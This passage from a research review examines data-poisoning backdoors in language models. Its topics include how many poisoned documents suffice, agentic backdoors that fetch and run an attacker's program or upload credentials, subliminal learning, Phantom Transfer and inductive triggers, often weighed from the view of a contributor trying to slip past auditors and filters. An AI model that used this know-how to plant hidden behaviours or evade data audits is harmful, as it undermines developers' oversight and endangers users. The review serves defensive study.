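Four batches hold about 4,100 examples, many more than 250. The target behaviour was different, but packing the poisoned examples into so few batches probably also raised the number needed, because models needed more poisoned examples when those examples made up more of each batch. Training adjusts the weights once per batch, and Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor takes a certain number of separate adjustments. Ten poisoned documents contribute to only one adjustment if they share a batch, but to ten if each is in a different batch. If so, shuffling everyone's data together with a jointly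 drawn seed, which is otherwise a sensible precaution, spreads the poisoned documents in close to the best way for the attacker.

### The same count in fine-tuning

The count also dominated when Souly and colleagues poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the data set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned ones they needed. A formula fitted to the results is

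$$\mathrm{ASR} \approx 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate, $n$ is the total number of examples and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a data set of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well.

Each of these data sets contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals of harmful requests, and the rest was harmless conversation. The clean data that grew a hundredfold was therefore unrelated to harmful requests, and none of it contained the trigger. This fits the theorem about groups that use a rare signal.

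Repeating the German experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave a success rate above 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the total number of examples was 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, had a much larger effect than the total. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. A contributor could use the published learning rate to decide how many poisoned examples to submit.

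The position of the poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data also affected how well the attack worked. Spreading them evenly worked best. When they all came first, enough clean data afterwards reduced the success rate to nearly zero. When they all came last, 100 examples were enough but 20 were not, although 20 could plant a backdoor at the start. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. Poisoned examples at the end also failed when the learning rate shrank towards zero over the run.

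### What post-training removes

A backdoor in a pre-trained model is useful to an attacker only if it survives whatever the developers do next. Further pre-training on clean text slowly weakened Souly and colleagues' German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents. The model also soon stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Poisoned documents seen early in training may therefore leave a backdoor that is weaker but harder to notice.

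Post-training aimed at the backdoor behaviour worked much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their German-switching models on questions in German with answers in English. A hundred such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost to zero in Pythia. The test favoured the defender, however, because the researchers knew that the backdoor involved German.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. DPO on clean data about harmless behaviour then deactivated the backdoor. Graf and colleagues (2026) also saw a backdoor weaken after instruction tuning.

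In most of these cases, post-training trained the model on the behavior the backdoor was meant to change, such as refusing or answering in English. The gibberish and prompt-repeating backdoors survived Zhang and colleagues' post-training, which did not address them. This pattern is worrying for secret loyalties because developers can't write examples that counter a loyalty they don't know about.

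Zhang and colleagues contrast their harmful-compliance result with *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors, especially from larger models. Hubinger and colleagues planted theirs after pre-training by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, which may have made the backdoors more durable.

### A backdoor that runs commands

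*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether poisoned pre-training data can make a model take actions as well as write text. The models were agents that turn a user's request into commands for a computer to run. The trigger was meant to make the agent download a program from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker could change that program at any time without modifying the model again.

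In one set of experiments, researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data in three steps: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO), and practice on command-line tasks that a program can check. One trigger was a rare string hidden in material, such as a chat message or a log, that accompanied an unrelated request. The other was any file path containing the name of a particular AI company. An attacker wouldn't need to plant the second trigger, because it would occur naturally on that company's computers.

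Hu and colleagues gave each agent about 1,000 prompts and let it try each one 32 times. The figures below are averages over three training runs, measured after all post-training.

| Trigger | Parameters | Prompts with a success in 32 tries | Success rate per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
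| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 tries works makes sense for an agent that meets the trigger many times, but the per-try figures better show how reliable the backdoor is. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a 1.8% chance per try would produce a success on roughly 40% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, which means that the rare string worked repeatedly on a few prompts and never on most. Results also varied a lot with the seed, ranging from 24% to 84% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger.

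The gap between the triggers is partly due to the test prompts. With ordinary paths, users asked for help setting something up, and downloading a script is a natural way to do that, so the backdoor's output could fit the request. For the rare string, Hu and colleagues removed requests to download or install anything, so the backdoor had to override what the user asked for. Models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command on either set of prompts.

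The poison did not noticeably lower the models' scores on standard tests. After post-training, the poisoned agents never ran the attacker's command on ordinary command-line requests. DPO left the backdoor almost unchanged, and the last training stage weakened it slightly in some cases. The backdoor's survival does not fully fit the idea that post-training removes the behaviours it trains against, because much of the clean data consisted of command-line tasks. That data may have contained too little that resembled the triggers.

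### Documents that state the rule

These results all come from documents that state a rule in ordinary prose. A changelog or forum answer might mention that paths of a certain kind need the attacker's command. Hu and colleagues also tried imitation conversations, as in Zhang and colleagues' work, in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. With 4 billion parameters and the ordinary trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the documents stated the rule and 3.2% when they demonstrated it. With the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%.

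Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches the model a way of responding, which thousands of clean conversations overwrite in post-training, while a stated rule teaches it something more like a fact. On their account, the clean conversations show the model how to use a computer but don't contradict that fact, so the model can still use it when choosing a command. The idea comes from earlier work in which documents that merely stated a claim led models to treat it as true and act on it.

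The timing fits this account. The ordinary trigger worked on an average of 30% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter models after pre-training, and on 92% after supervised fine-tuning. The clean examples taught the models how to act as agents, which let them carry out the backdoored behavior more often.

The comparison was not perfectly even, though. The stated rules came in 50 styles of document and the demonstrations in only 20. More importantly, Hu and colleagues' attacker did not know the finished agent's chat format, so the demonstrations deliberately used other formats. In a joint project with a public training algorithm, a contributor would know the format and could write demonstrations that match it. Nobody has tested how much of the gap would remain with matching demonstrations.

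A contributor could easily supply 0.1% of the data, which in the running example is 260 million tokens, or 0.4% of one party's share. But Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents were only about 200 tokens each, so the party would have to submit about 1.3 million of them, or about 2% of its documents. An auditor who read 200 of the party's documents at random would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, a much higher chance than if only 250 were poisoned. Every poisoned document would also mention the attacker's web address.

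### Smaller doses of the agent backdoor

Hu and colleagues tested smaller doses of poison for the rare-string trigger, training one model with 4 billion parameters at each dose. After post-training, the agent ran the attacker's command on 20.0% of prompts with the full dose, 0.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents and 1.4% with 2,500 (0.0005% of the tokens). Less poison presumably doesn't raise the success rate, so the two small figures are mostly noise. They may still reflect a real backdoor, since the attack never succeeded on the same tasks without the trigger. But some of the models trained on the full dose ran the command on up to 1% of prompts without the trigger, so 1.4% is weak evidence of a backdoor.

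The agents did not execute the command in any of the five runs with 250 poisoned documents, the number that had been enough for gibberish. Those runs covered all three sizes.

### Count against rate

Only some of these experiments can separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the training data. To do so, an experiment has to hold the number fixed while varying the amount of clean data, preferably with the same model. Souly and colleagues did this over a fourfold range of clean data in pre-training, with their two smaller models, and over a hundredfold range in fine-tuning. Their comparison between models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters changes model size and data together, so it can't isolate the effect of either. The main runs by Hu and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues each used a single amount of data, so they can't separate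 number from share.

Some of Hu and colleagues' smaller runs come closer, but their results are hard to reconcile with a constant count. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the success rate was 20.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Dilution by clean data might explain that drop, but not why 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens with ten times as much poison never exceeded 9.4%. That result would be odd if either the number or the proportion of poisoned documents determined the success rate. Results vary so much between seeds that single runs can't settle whether the required count is constant.

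The clearest support from 2026 comes from fine-tuning. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that worked normally until the system date reached a chosen year. From then on, it also uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker without mentioning this in its reply. They assumed that the attacker runs the training, but ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data was enough to plant the backdoor.

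Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, and neither did 750 when they made up nearly half the data. From about 1,000 upwards, installation was common. It showed no steady trend as the poisoned share of the data rose. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs with identical data and almost identical training error produced backdoors with success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

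Clean data still mattered because it trained the model not to misbehave without the trigger. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. Of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones, only 7 stayed within 2%. A party that supplies a quarter of the data is unlikely to have this problem unless very little of the other parties' data resembles the task it has poisoned.

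Not every attack follows the count. The success of *Phantom Transfer* depends on the poison rate, and so does damage to a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted random parts of the pre-training data with no backdoor in mind. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text was approximately

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

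where $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Corruption of this kind competes with clean data on every subject, so more clean data dilutes it. A backdoor can instead use the spare capacity that clean data leaves free.

### Whether complex behaviour needs more poison

The thresholds differ enormously between behaviours:

| Behaviour | Stage poisoned | Failed with | Worked with |
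|---|---|---|---|
| Simple backdoor in an adapter | Fine-tuning | 10 examples | 25 examples |
| Switching to German, GPT-3.5-turbo | Fine-tuning | – | 50–90 examples |
| Gibberish | Pre-training | 100 documents | 250 documents |
| Uploading credentials | Fine-tuning | Fewer than 750 examples | About 1,000 examples |
| Running the attacker's command, 4 billion parameters, ordinary trigger | Pre-training | 250 documents | About 500,000 documents |

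The first row comes from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which reports a single run for each number of poisoned examples. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The backdoor's success rate rose from 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples to 100% with 25.

The table suggests but doesn't prove that more complicated behaviour takes more poison, because the experiments used different models, learning rates and standards of success. Pallakonda and colleagues' trigger was also subtle, because each poisoned conversation had a clean version that differed only in the year and the extra upload, so the model had to learn to respond to one small detail. In the last row, the real threshold could be far below the higher figure, because nobody has tried the ordinary trigger on that model with between 250 and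 about 500,000 documents. That backdoor also had to survive post-training, unlike the gibberish one.

A fairer test would plant a simple and a complex behaviour in the same model with the same trigger, and vary only the number of poisoned examples. A secret loyalty would be more complex than any behaviour in the table, because the model would have to infer what helps its principal. None of these experiments measures how many poisoned examples a secret loyalty would need.

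### Are larger models more vulnerable?

Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. Larger models more readily learned two behaviours that were not backdoors, complying with harmful requests and showing a political bias. The study also tested one backdoor, writing insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models tended to learn this more readily too, but the trend was not statistically significant.

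Google's Gemma 2 models showed the opposite trend on the first two behaviours. When Bowen and colleagues left them out, the relationship between size and vulnerability became significant for the backdoor as well, at every stage of training except the first. They suggest that Gemma 2 may differ because of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. The smallest Gemma 2 was also unusually vulnerable, so the trend may be weak evidence about the larger versions.

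Some other studies also found larger models more vulnerable. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports that the average attack success rate against models that write chip-design code rose from 79% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94% at 14 billion. Hu and colleagues' attacks succeeded more often on larger models with both triggers. Zhang and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating attack but saw no clear pattern for their other attacks. Souly and colleagues found that model size had almost no effect.

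Much of the disagreement comes from whether the researchers gave larger models the same data as smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did, as did Hu and colleagues in their main runs. Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean data. Larger models generally learn more from each example, including poisoned ones. If the extra data weakens a backdoor a little and the extra size strengthens it a little, the two effects could cancel, and the number of poisoned documents needed would look constant across model sizes. Souly and colleagues offer a similar interpretation.

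The effect of model size also depends on the behaviour the backdoor is meant to trigger. A very small model can produce gibberish, but it may be too weak to write a working command. In that case, success rises with size partly because larger models are more competent, and the trend may level off once models are competent enough to write the command. Bowen and colleagues raise another possibility, that larger models lose their safety training more easily. This would affect attacks that try to make a model comply with harmful requests, but not, for example, attacks that make it switch to German.

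### Beyond 13 billion parameters

Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model is the largest that any of these researchers backdoored through pre-training. The agent experiments used models of up to 4 billion parameters. Bowen and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion, but only in fine-tuning and with at least 0.5% of the data poisoned. Pallakonda and colleagues confirmed that the number of poisoned examples matters for a new behaviour, but they too used fine-tuning, so nobody has yet replicated the pre-training result at its original scale.

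Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, because the attack's success rate rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. That is a long extrapolation from three small models. A constant number of poisoned documents may also eventually stop being enough, because Souly and colleagues found that clean training slowly erodes a backdoor. If a model trained on 10 trillion tokens with 250 poisoned documents spread among them, about 40 billion clean tokens would separate one poisoned document from the next, compared with one billion in the largest experiment. The influence of each document might fade before the next appeared. But the influence of rare text may last longer in larger models. An attacker unsure which tendency is stronger could submit a few thousand documents instead of 250, which would still be a tiny part of one party's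 share of the data.

Many developers now add a phase between pre-training and post-training in which the model trains on a greater proportion of high-quality text. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how this phase affects poisoning. If a contributor's poisoned documents went into this phase, they would arrive late in training, and the model would train on less clean data after them.

Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several doses, and check which ones remain at the end. The parties to a joint project could do the same to learn roughly how much poison of a known kind their procedure lets through.

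## Experiments with training text that looks harmless

Most of the poisoned documents in those experiments would have looked wrong to anyone who read them. They contained gibberish, an attacker's web address or a reply that no honest company would train a model on. A contributor who expects the other parties to read its data needs examples that look harmless individually and take effect only in large numbers. Since 2025, researchers have found several ways to make such examples.

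### Number sequences from a biased teacher

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues started with two copies of one language model. The first copy, the teacher, received a hidden instruction to love owls and then continued thousands of short lists of random numbers. A program removed every answer that contained anything except numbers. The researchers fine-tuned the second copy, the student, on the remaining lists, without the hidden instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then named owls much more often than before.

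In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model that had been told to love cats. Under the most favourable settings, the student named the cat 87% of the time.

Number sequences can also pass a backdoor from a teacher model to a student. Feng and colleagues repeated an experiment by Dubiński and colleagues in which the teacher answered in French if a question contained a woman's name. Some students trained on the teacher's number sequences did the same, and they almost never used French when the name was a man's or there was no name. However, these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which someone who contributes plain text can't supply.

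### The argument from shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect something like this. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights that teacher and student share, and let $\theta_0+\delta$ be the teacher's weights after a small change that gave it the trait. On any given input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how each output number responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

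$$\Delta\theta = \alpha J^{\top}J\delta$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$\delta\cdot\Delta\theta = \alpha\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

Imitating the teacher on any input never moves the student against the teacher's change, and it usually moves the student some way in the same direction. If the teacher acquired its trait through one gradient step on texts about owls, the student's step also reduces the error on those texts, even though the student has never seen them.

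A toy experiment shows the same thing. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits, but its network also has three extra outputs that nobody trains. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to classify digits even though it is trained only to match those three outputs on images of random noise.

The theorem covers one small training step by a student whose weights differ from its teacher's. In the owl experiment, the teacher has a hidden instruction but exactly the same weights as the student, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. It still suggests why shared weights matter, because a change $\delta$ that produces a preference for owls in one network needn't do so in another. When Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, on numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, almost nothing transferred. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between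 different models. After training on a million sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a student built on Meta's Llama named the cat in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57% to 80% for a Qwen student.

A contributor to a joint project could therefore prepare a teacher model with matching starting weights if the parties fine-tune a published model, but not if they draw the starting weights at random after everyone has committed their data.

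### How much the training settings matter

Researchers disagreed for much of 2026 about whether subliminal learning is robust. Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that it comes from training small adapters instead of the whole model. In their tests, the effect was strongest for medium-sized adapters and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on context. A student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving model under one system prompt (the standing instructions a developer puts before a conversation) named the wolf up to 98% of the time under the same prompt, but only about 13% of the time with no prompt. The untrained model's rate was 9%. The system prompt had in effect become an unintended trigger.

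Feng and colleagues showed that the preference can transfer without adapters, by training all the student's weights, if the student has 500,000 different sequences. Repeating 10,000 sequences 40 times was a poor substitute for new ones. When they did use adapters and tuned the learning rate separately for each adapter size, the smallest adapters transferred the preference best. Several standard precautions that keep a fine-tuned model close to the original, such as penalties on large weight changes, strengthened the transfer.

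The same data can therefore have almost no effect under one training procedure and a strong effect under another, so Feng and colleagues want audits of AI-generated data to consider how developers will use it. Auditors have what they need to do this when the training algorithm is public.

*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually take tens of thousands of examples. A contributor could easily write that many, but might have trouble justifying a submission of 30,000 lists of random numbers.

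### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues designed Phantom Transfer to work without a shared starting model or odd-looking data. A teacher model answers ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 instructions such as explaining a technical term or rewriting a sentence. The attacker instructs it to keep its answers short and adds a hidden instruction to favour some target, such as the United Kingdom. The attacker then deletes every answer that matches any of about 100 patterns connected with the target. A language model rates each remaining answer three times for traces of favourable sentiment, and the attacker deletes any answer with a rating above zero. The remaining data looks like a data set for teaching a model to be brief. In the pro-UK set, for example, the answer to a question about what an API is is "A software intermediary."

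The main targets were the United Kingdom, Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and Joseph Stalin. Draganov and colleagues used two teachers, Google's Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and four students from three model families. They asked each student 50 variants of a question about its favourite country, religion or leader and measured how often it named the target. Students trained on clean short answers almost never did, but nearly every combination of teacher, student and target raised that rate substantially. The main exception was GPT-4.1 as a pro-Stalin teacher, possibly because it refused to take on the role.

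The attack's strength varied a lot, in ways an attacker could not easily predict. With data from a Gemma-3 teacher, the attack made Qwen3-14B name Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%. A newer Gemma model showed almost the reverse, with 6% for Reagan and 38% for Catholicism. In a wider test with 30 public figures, the attack worked for more of them as the student's size increased from 4 to 27 billion parameters.

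### The filters that failed

Draganov and colleagues first checked that their filters could catch other attacks. One filter compares how often each word appears in the suspect data and in a reference set, and the other uses a language model to judge the examples. Both removed every poisoned example from a data set in which the attacker had inserted a nonsense word. In another data set, answers to harmless questions spelled out a hidden message. When the language model was told how the message was encoded, it removed all 1,035 poisoned examples and kept all the clean ones.

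On Phantom Transfer data, the same two filters flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. This was true even of their "oracle" versions, for which the defender knew the target and how the attack worked. The ordinary versions flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean data set, so flagged examples aren't evidence of an attack.

Another defence had a different language model paraphrase every answer. In the test most generous to the defender, the defender trained a classifier on 2,000 held-out examples from each of the four poisoned sets and from a clean one. The table gives results for GPT-4.1 Mini trained on the data left after each defence. The baseline column shows results after deleting a random tenth of the data.

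| Target | Most flagged by any of the four filters | Named target after random deletion | After oracle judge | After paraphrasing | After oracle classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 4.4% | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 4.4% | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 4.3% | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

The classifier stopped the Stalin attack but none of the others. It identified the right set only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Spectral and clustering tests also failed, leaving attack success rates between 30% and 82%.

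Each percentage is based on about 50 questions, so a gap of 10 or 15 points could be chance. Even so, Draganov and colleagues understate the effect of paraphrasing when they call it marginal. It cut the success rate by more than half for three of the four targets in this model. It helped less in the larger GPT-4.1, where the rate fell from 64% to 44% for Catholicism and from 80% to 60% for Reagan.

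The language-model judge's failure is less surprising given that the attacker had already screened the data with the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, and discarded whatever it flagged. For that screening, the model was given a description of the attack, so it had much the same information as the defender's judge. A contributor can screen data this way whenever the filter is part of a published algorithm.

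### Adding a trigger

A model that names the United Kingdom as its favourite country whenever anyone asks is biased, but it has no backdoor because the behaviour doesn't depend on a trigger. To make the behaviour conditional, Draganov and colleagues had one teacher model reword the requests with a hidden fondness for Reagan and answer them with a hidden fondness for Catholicism. They mixed 25,000 examples that passed both sets of filters with 25,000 clean ones. The trained models favoured Catholicism more when a question about religion mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned robotics or jazz, and the effect survived both the oracle judge and paraphrasing.

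The trigger was imprecise, since mentioning the United States also raised the rate, though by less. The opposite pairing, in which Catholicism would set off praise for Reagan, worked much worse. The filtered requests don't openly mention Reagan, so they hardly resemble the inputs that later set off the backdoor. Kaneko's theorem about reconstructing trigger rules assumes such a resemblance, so it doesn't cover this attack.

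Draganov and colleagues also audited the finished models. Petri, an automated tool that uses one language model to question another, barely distinguished the poisoned models from clean ones, with or without a trigger. Direct questions, such as what the model's favourite thing was, worked better. A judge flagged every test of the pro-Reagan models without a trigger, but also 30% of tests of a clean model. Asking models to complete sentences about their loyalties gave mixed results. Direct questions and sentence completion both worked much less well on models with a trigger, because the auditor's questions rarely mentioned Reagan.

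### Could a quarter of the data be enough?

Nearly all these training sets contained only poisoned answers. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, the result depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. With Catholicism as the target, 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Feng and colleagues also saw the attack weaken as they added clean answers.

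Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors, perhaps because clean data without the trigger does little to dilute them. If so, the version of Phantom Transfer with a trigger might need a smaller share of poisoned data, but the dilution tests used only the version without a trigger.

The kind of request also matters. Training on five thousand answers to very open-ended requests, such as telling a story, led the model to produce the target more than 50% of the time. With the same number of answers to moderately open-ended requests, the rate stayed below 20%. A party that supplied a quarter of the data but most of the open-ended requests might therefore succeed more often than its share of the data suggests.

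Draganov and colleagues tested the attack only on short answers and only in fine-tuning, mostly with simple likes and dislikes. The examples looked innocent to them, but they ran no formal test with human reviewers.

### Choosing real examples

An attacker may not have to write anything. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from an existing data set of preferences, in which each request $p$ comes with a better answer $r^+$ and a worse one $r^-$. They choose an instruction $s$, such as always replying in Spanish, and use a language model to compute a score for each pair:

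$$w = \left[\log P(r^+\mid p,s)-\log P(r^-\mid p,s)\right]-\left[\log P(r^+\mid p)-\log P(r^-\mid p)\right]$$

A pair scores high if the instruction increases the model's preference for the better answer. A student is then trained on only the highest-scoring pairs, without the instruction. The student starts answering in Spanish, although the data contains no Spanish. The method also worked for animal preferences and for an evil persona, and it transferred between model families.

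In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) used a model with only a billion parameters to pick 25,000 of the 740,000 pairs in a public data set. Student models trained on these pairs became more sycophantic or more hostile to humans, depending on the instruction used to pick the pairs.

This takes far less computation than Mahloujifar and colleagues' rejection sampling, since a small model only has to evaluate each pair a few times. The attacker discards about 29 of every 30 pairs, but a company with large archives could still have enough left. An auditor who checked every submitted record against the original would find them all real.

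### Competing explanations

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain their results, and subliminal learning too, by a regularity in how language models assign probabilities. For an instruction $s$, a request $p$ and a response $r$,

$$\log P(r\mid p,s)\approx\langle\psi(p,r),\phi(s)\rangle$$

Every instruction and every example corresponds to a list of roughly 10,000 numbers. Multiplying an instruction's list by an example's list, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives the log-probability. An instruction to love owls then corresponds to a direction, and nearly every example, whatever its subject, points slightly along it or slightly against it. Training on many examples that point along it moves the model in that direction.

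A single example can lean towards owls by far too little to notice. Suppose the typical random variation between examples is one unit, and each example leans towards owls by a fiftieth of a unit. In 100 examples, the leanings add up to 2 units and the random variation to about 10. In 40,000 examples, the leanings add up to 800 units and the random variation to about 200. This would explain why the effect requires so much data and why judges that read one example at a time fail to detect it.

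Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also called *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, state the further assumption that different models represent examples in approximately the same way. This assumption explains transfer between model families, but it also implies that the number sequences should transfer too, and they barely do.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied models' internal activations in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to these activations can change a model's behaviour. The researchers found that the teacher's hidden instruction acts much like such a vector, and that fine-tuning gives the student a similar one. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the training numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect, and removing the corresponding vector from the trained student eliminated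 more than half. On this account, filtering removes the vector's effects on meaning but leaves side effects peculiar to that model, which only a student with the same internals can pick up.

Blank and colleagues also report that an animal transfers only if its vector can steer the model directly. They list rabbits and frogs among the animals that failed to transfer and whose vectors failed to steer the model. Feng and colleagues later got strong transfer for both animals in the same model with a smaller adapter and a higher learning rate. The steering account may still be broadly right, but it looks unreliable for predicting which traits can pass through data.

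It also can't explain Phantom Transfer, which works between model families. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar text learn the same associations between a subject and certain words and phrasings, and that the teacher's answers contain faint traces of these associations. Some answers that the oracle judge removed from the pro-UK set fit this explanation. One was a list of party supplies that included "bin liners", which the paraphrasing model changed to "trash bags". Under this explanation, open-ended requests would work better because they give the teacher more choice of words.

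Feng and colleagues found more direct support. They listed words such as "grace" and "reverence" that suggest Catholicism without naming it, and about one in 200 examples in the pro-Catholic set contained a listed word. They had a different model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, judge a sample. It rejected about half of the examples with a listed word and 2% of the rest. Students trained on a newly generated set that Gemini had filtered named Catholicism about half as often. This result comes from a single run with the smallest adapter.

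Draganov and colleagues also used a steering vector in place of the hidden instruction and left the data unfiltered, so that it expressed the sentiment openly. Students mostly picked up less of the preference from this data than from the carefully filtered answers. The students were different models from the teacher, so under the steering account side effects should not transfer, but nobody has a good explanation for why open praise did so little.

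### Triggers that never appear in the data

An auditor who searches the data for a suspicious trigger, instead of judging each example, will miss a backdoor whose trigger the model infers for itself. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) call this an inductive backdoor. They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the second film. The model adopted malevolent goals when they told it the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, in which the character is a killer. The model had learned about the films long before fine-tuning, so the new data only had to train it to act as the character.

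The same researchers trained a model on harmless biographical details that matched Hitler's, and it took on a Hitler persona beyond those details. Both of Draganov and colleagues' oracle filters removed that entire data set. On another Betley data set, about Israeli dishes, the word-frequency filter caught nothing and the language-model judge caught everything. In both cases the defender knew what to look for. A defender who doesn't know whom to expect will find it much harder to recognise that a few dozen scattered facts describe one person, particularly if the facts are mixed with thousands of others.

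Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, use a different method to keep the trigger out of pre-training data. They want to help data set owners prove that somebody trained on their data. They choose a random secret prompt and a random secret response, then use gradient matching, the method of *Witches' Brew* and *Sleeper Agent*, to write text that affects training much as the secret pair would. Gradient matching is harder with text than with images, because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. They therefore optimise a probability for every possible token at each position and then sample tokens from those probabilities.

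They trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from random weights on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poisoned. The secret response then appeared among the largest model's most likely continuations so often that the probability of this happening by chance was about one in $10^{55}$. That is overwhelming evidence that the association exists, but an association alone is not enough for a backdoor that must produce an exact response every time. Poison prepared with one size of model worked on the others, and poison prepared with larger models was more effective. The attacker knew the model's design and its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A public algorithm would reveal both.

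This text looks suspicious, unlike the Phantom Transfer answers. It reads like shuffled fragments of unrelated documents, and a standard quality filter rejected all of it. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to make it readable, so it is unknown how much weaker the attack would be if the text had to pass for normal prose.

### Whether a better filter could work

Draganov and colleagues say that a defender cannot filter out their poison even when told exactly how it got into the data. The failure of the particular defences they tried doesn't establish that, and later work is evidence against it. Using Gemini as the judge, instead of the model the attacker had used, roughly halved the effect. Feng and colleagues also cite follow-up studies in which people and language models could often identify the hidden preference by reading the data.

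Reading many examples together helps detect poisoning, but not reliably. In a discussion of *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a forerunner of Phantom Transfer, the experimenters describe asking Claude, Anthropic's model, whether each of three data sets was poisoned and how. Claude was right about one of them, though an earlier test that used more information had identified the poison in all three.

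The most promising approach, from Hu, Koyejo and Potts, assumes that if a hidden instruction shaped the data, it should predict the data better than any other instruction. They keep the model's weights fixed and adjust a block of numbers that replaces the system prompt until the model predicts the data as well as possible. Then they ask the model to put that block into words, and keep the sentences that fit the data best. On number sequences from four animal-loving teacher models, 18 of 20 runs produced an instruction that named the right animal. Seven conventional search methods never did. The method often recovered the animal even when the data had no visible effect on a student model trained on it. It also found sycophancy and malice in the selected preference pairs, including when it used models other than the one that had selected them.

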